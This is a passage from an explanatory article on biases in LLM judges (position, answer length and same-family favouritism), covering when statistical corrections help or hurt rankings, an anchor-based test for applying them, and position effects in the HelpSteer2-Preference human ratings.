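| Effect | Estimate, in log-odds | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Being shown first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 |
| Length, per standard deviation | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 |
| Same model family | +0.411 | none |

The text calls the position bias confirmed, but the printed interval includes zero. The upper limit may be missing a minus sign, because an interval from −0.253 to −0.076 would be centred on the estimate.

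The family effect is harder to interpret. If GPT-4 prefers OpenAI's models, the reason could be favouritism or a real difference in quality, and one judge's verdicts fit both explanations equally well. The paper also reports that the correction raised the scores of models from the judge's own family, whereas removing favouritism should lower them.

Answer length poses the same problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons alone cannot separate a judge's preference for length from the effect of quality. The usual methods still produce an estimate of that preference because they add a prior, an assumption about which values are likely. A common prior treats quality and length as unrelated, so any part of the judge's scores that correlates with length is counted as bias. If better answers really are longer, the correction also removes some of the real quality difference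 from the scores. In the paper's simulations, correcting for length stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

The results on real judges follow this pattern. The first and last two rows give the share of the truly best answers that the ranking found, and the two LLMBar rows give agreement with human labels.

| Material | Does length go with quality? | Uncorrected | Corrected |
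|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed answers, five cheaper judges | No | 50–80% | 76–100% |
| LLMBar, one set of misleading pairs | No | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | Judge and humans favour length equally | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval summaries | Yes | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar answers | Yes | 58% | 52% |

The LLMBar corrections used the human labels to estimate the effect of length, so they show what correction can achieve with trusted labels. On SummEval and Nectar, where the correction relied on the prior, it made the rankings worse.

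The paper's test for whether to apply a correction needs a small set of trusted comparisons, called anchors. A researcher ranks the answers with and without the correction, and keeps the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one. The paper reports 6,000 trials for each number of anchors, using five judges and 60 sets of answers. The test allowed a harmful correction twice with five anchors and never with ten or more, although the true rate with ten or more could still be as high as 6% because there were only 60 sets.

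The test often misses corrections that would help. With 40 anchors, it allowed 59% of them, and the rankings identified 76% of the best answers, compared with 85% when the correction was always applied. Labelling 40 anchors with a stronger AI judge cost about 14 cents per set, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts. If the stronger judge shares the cheap judge's preference for length, its labels can't reveal the bias.

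### Why position is different

Comparisons can identify a position term without trusted labels because the same answer can appear in either slot. This works for both people and AI judges, but only if the order varies independently of answer quality.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when that isn't certain. Three to five people rated each AI response in a pair separately, then chose between the two, with no option to declare a tie. After the researchers combined the choices, the second response was ahead on 41.6% of the pairs and the first on 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. The remaining pairs were tied.

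Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If position were the only cause, the pooled choices would imply a b of about −0.13, much weaker than the −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini in *BayesJudge*. The comparison is rough because the human figure combines several people's choices and mixes close pairs with easy ones.

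The separate ratings show a similar gap, with the second response scoring higher for helpfulness on 39.3% of pairs and the first on 33.9%. The second response therefore had an advantage before annotators chose a winner, which is consistent with the second responses being better. But annotators could see both responses when they rated them, so reading order could have affected the ratings too. Showing a random half of the pairs in the opposite order would have separated the two explanations, because an advantage due to quality would have moved to the first response in those pairs.
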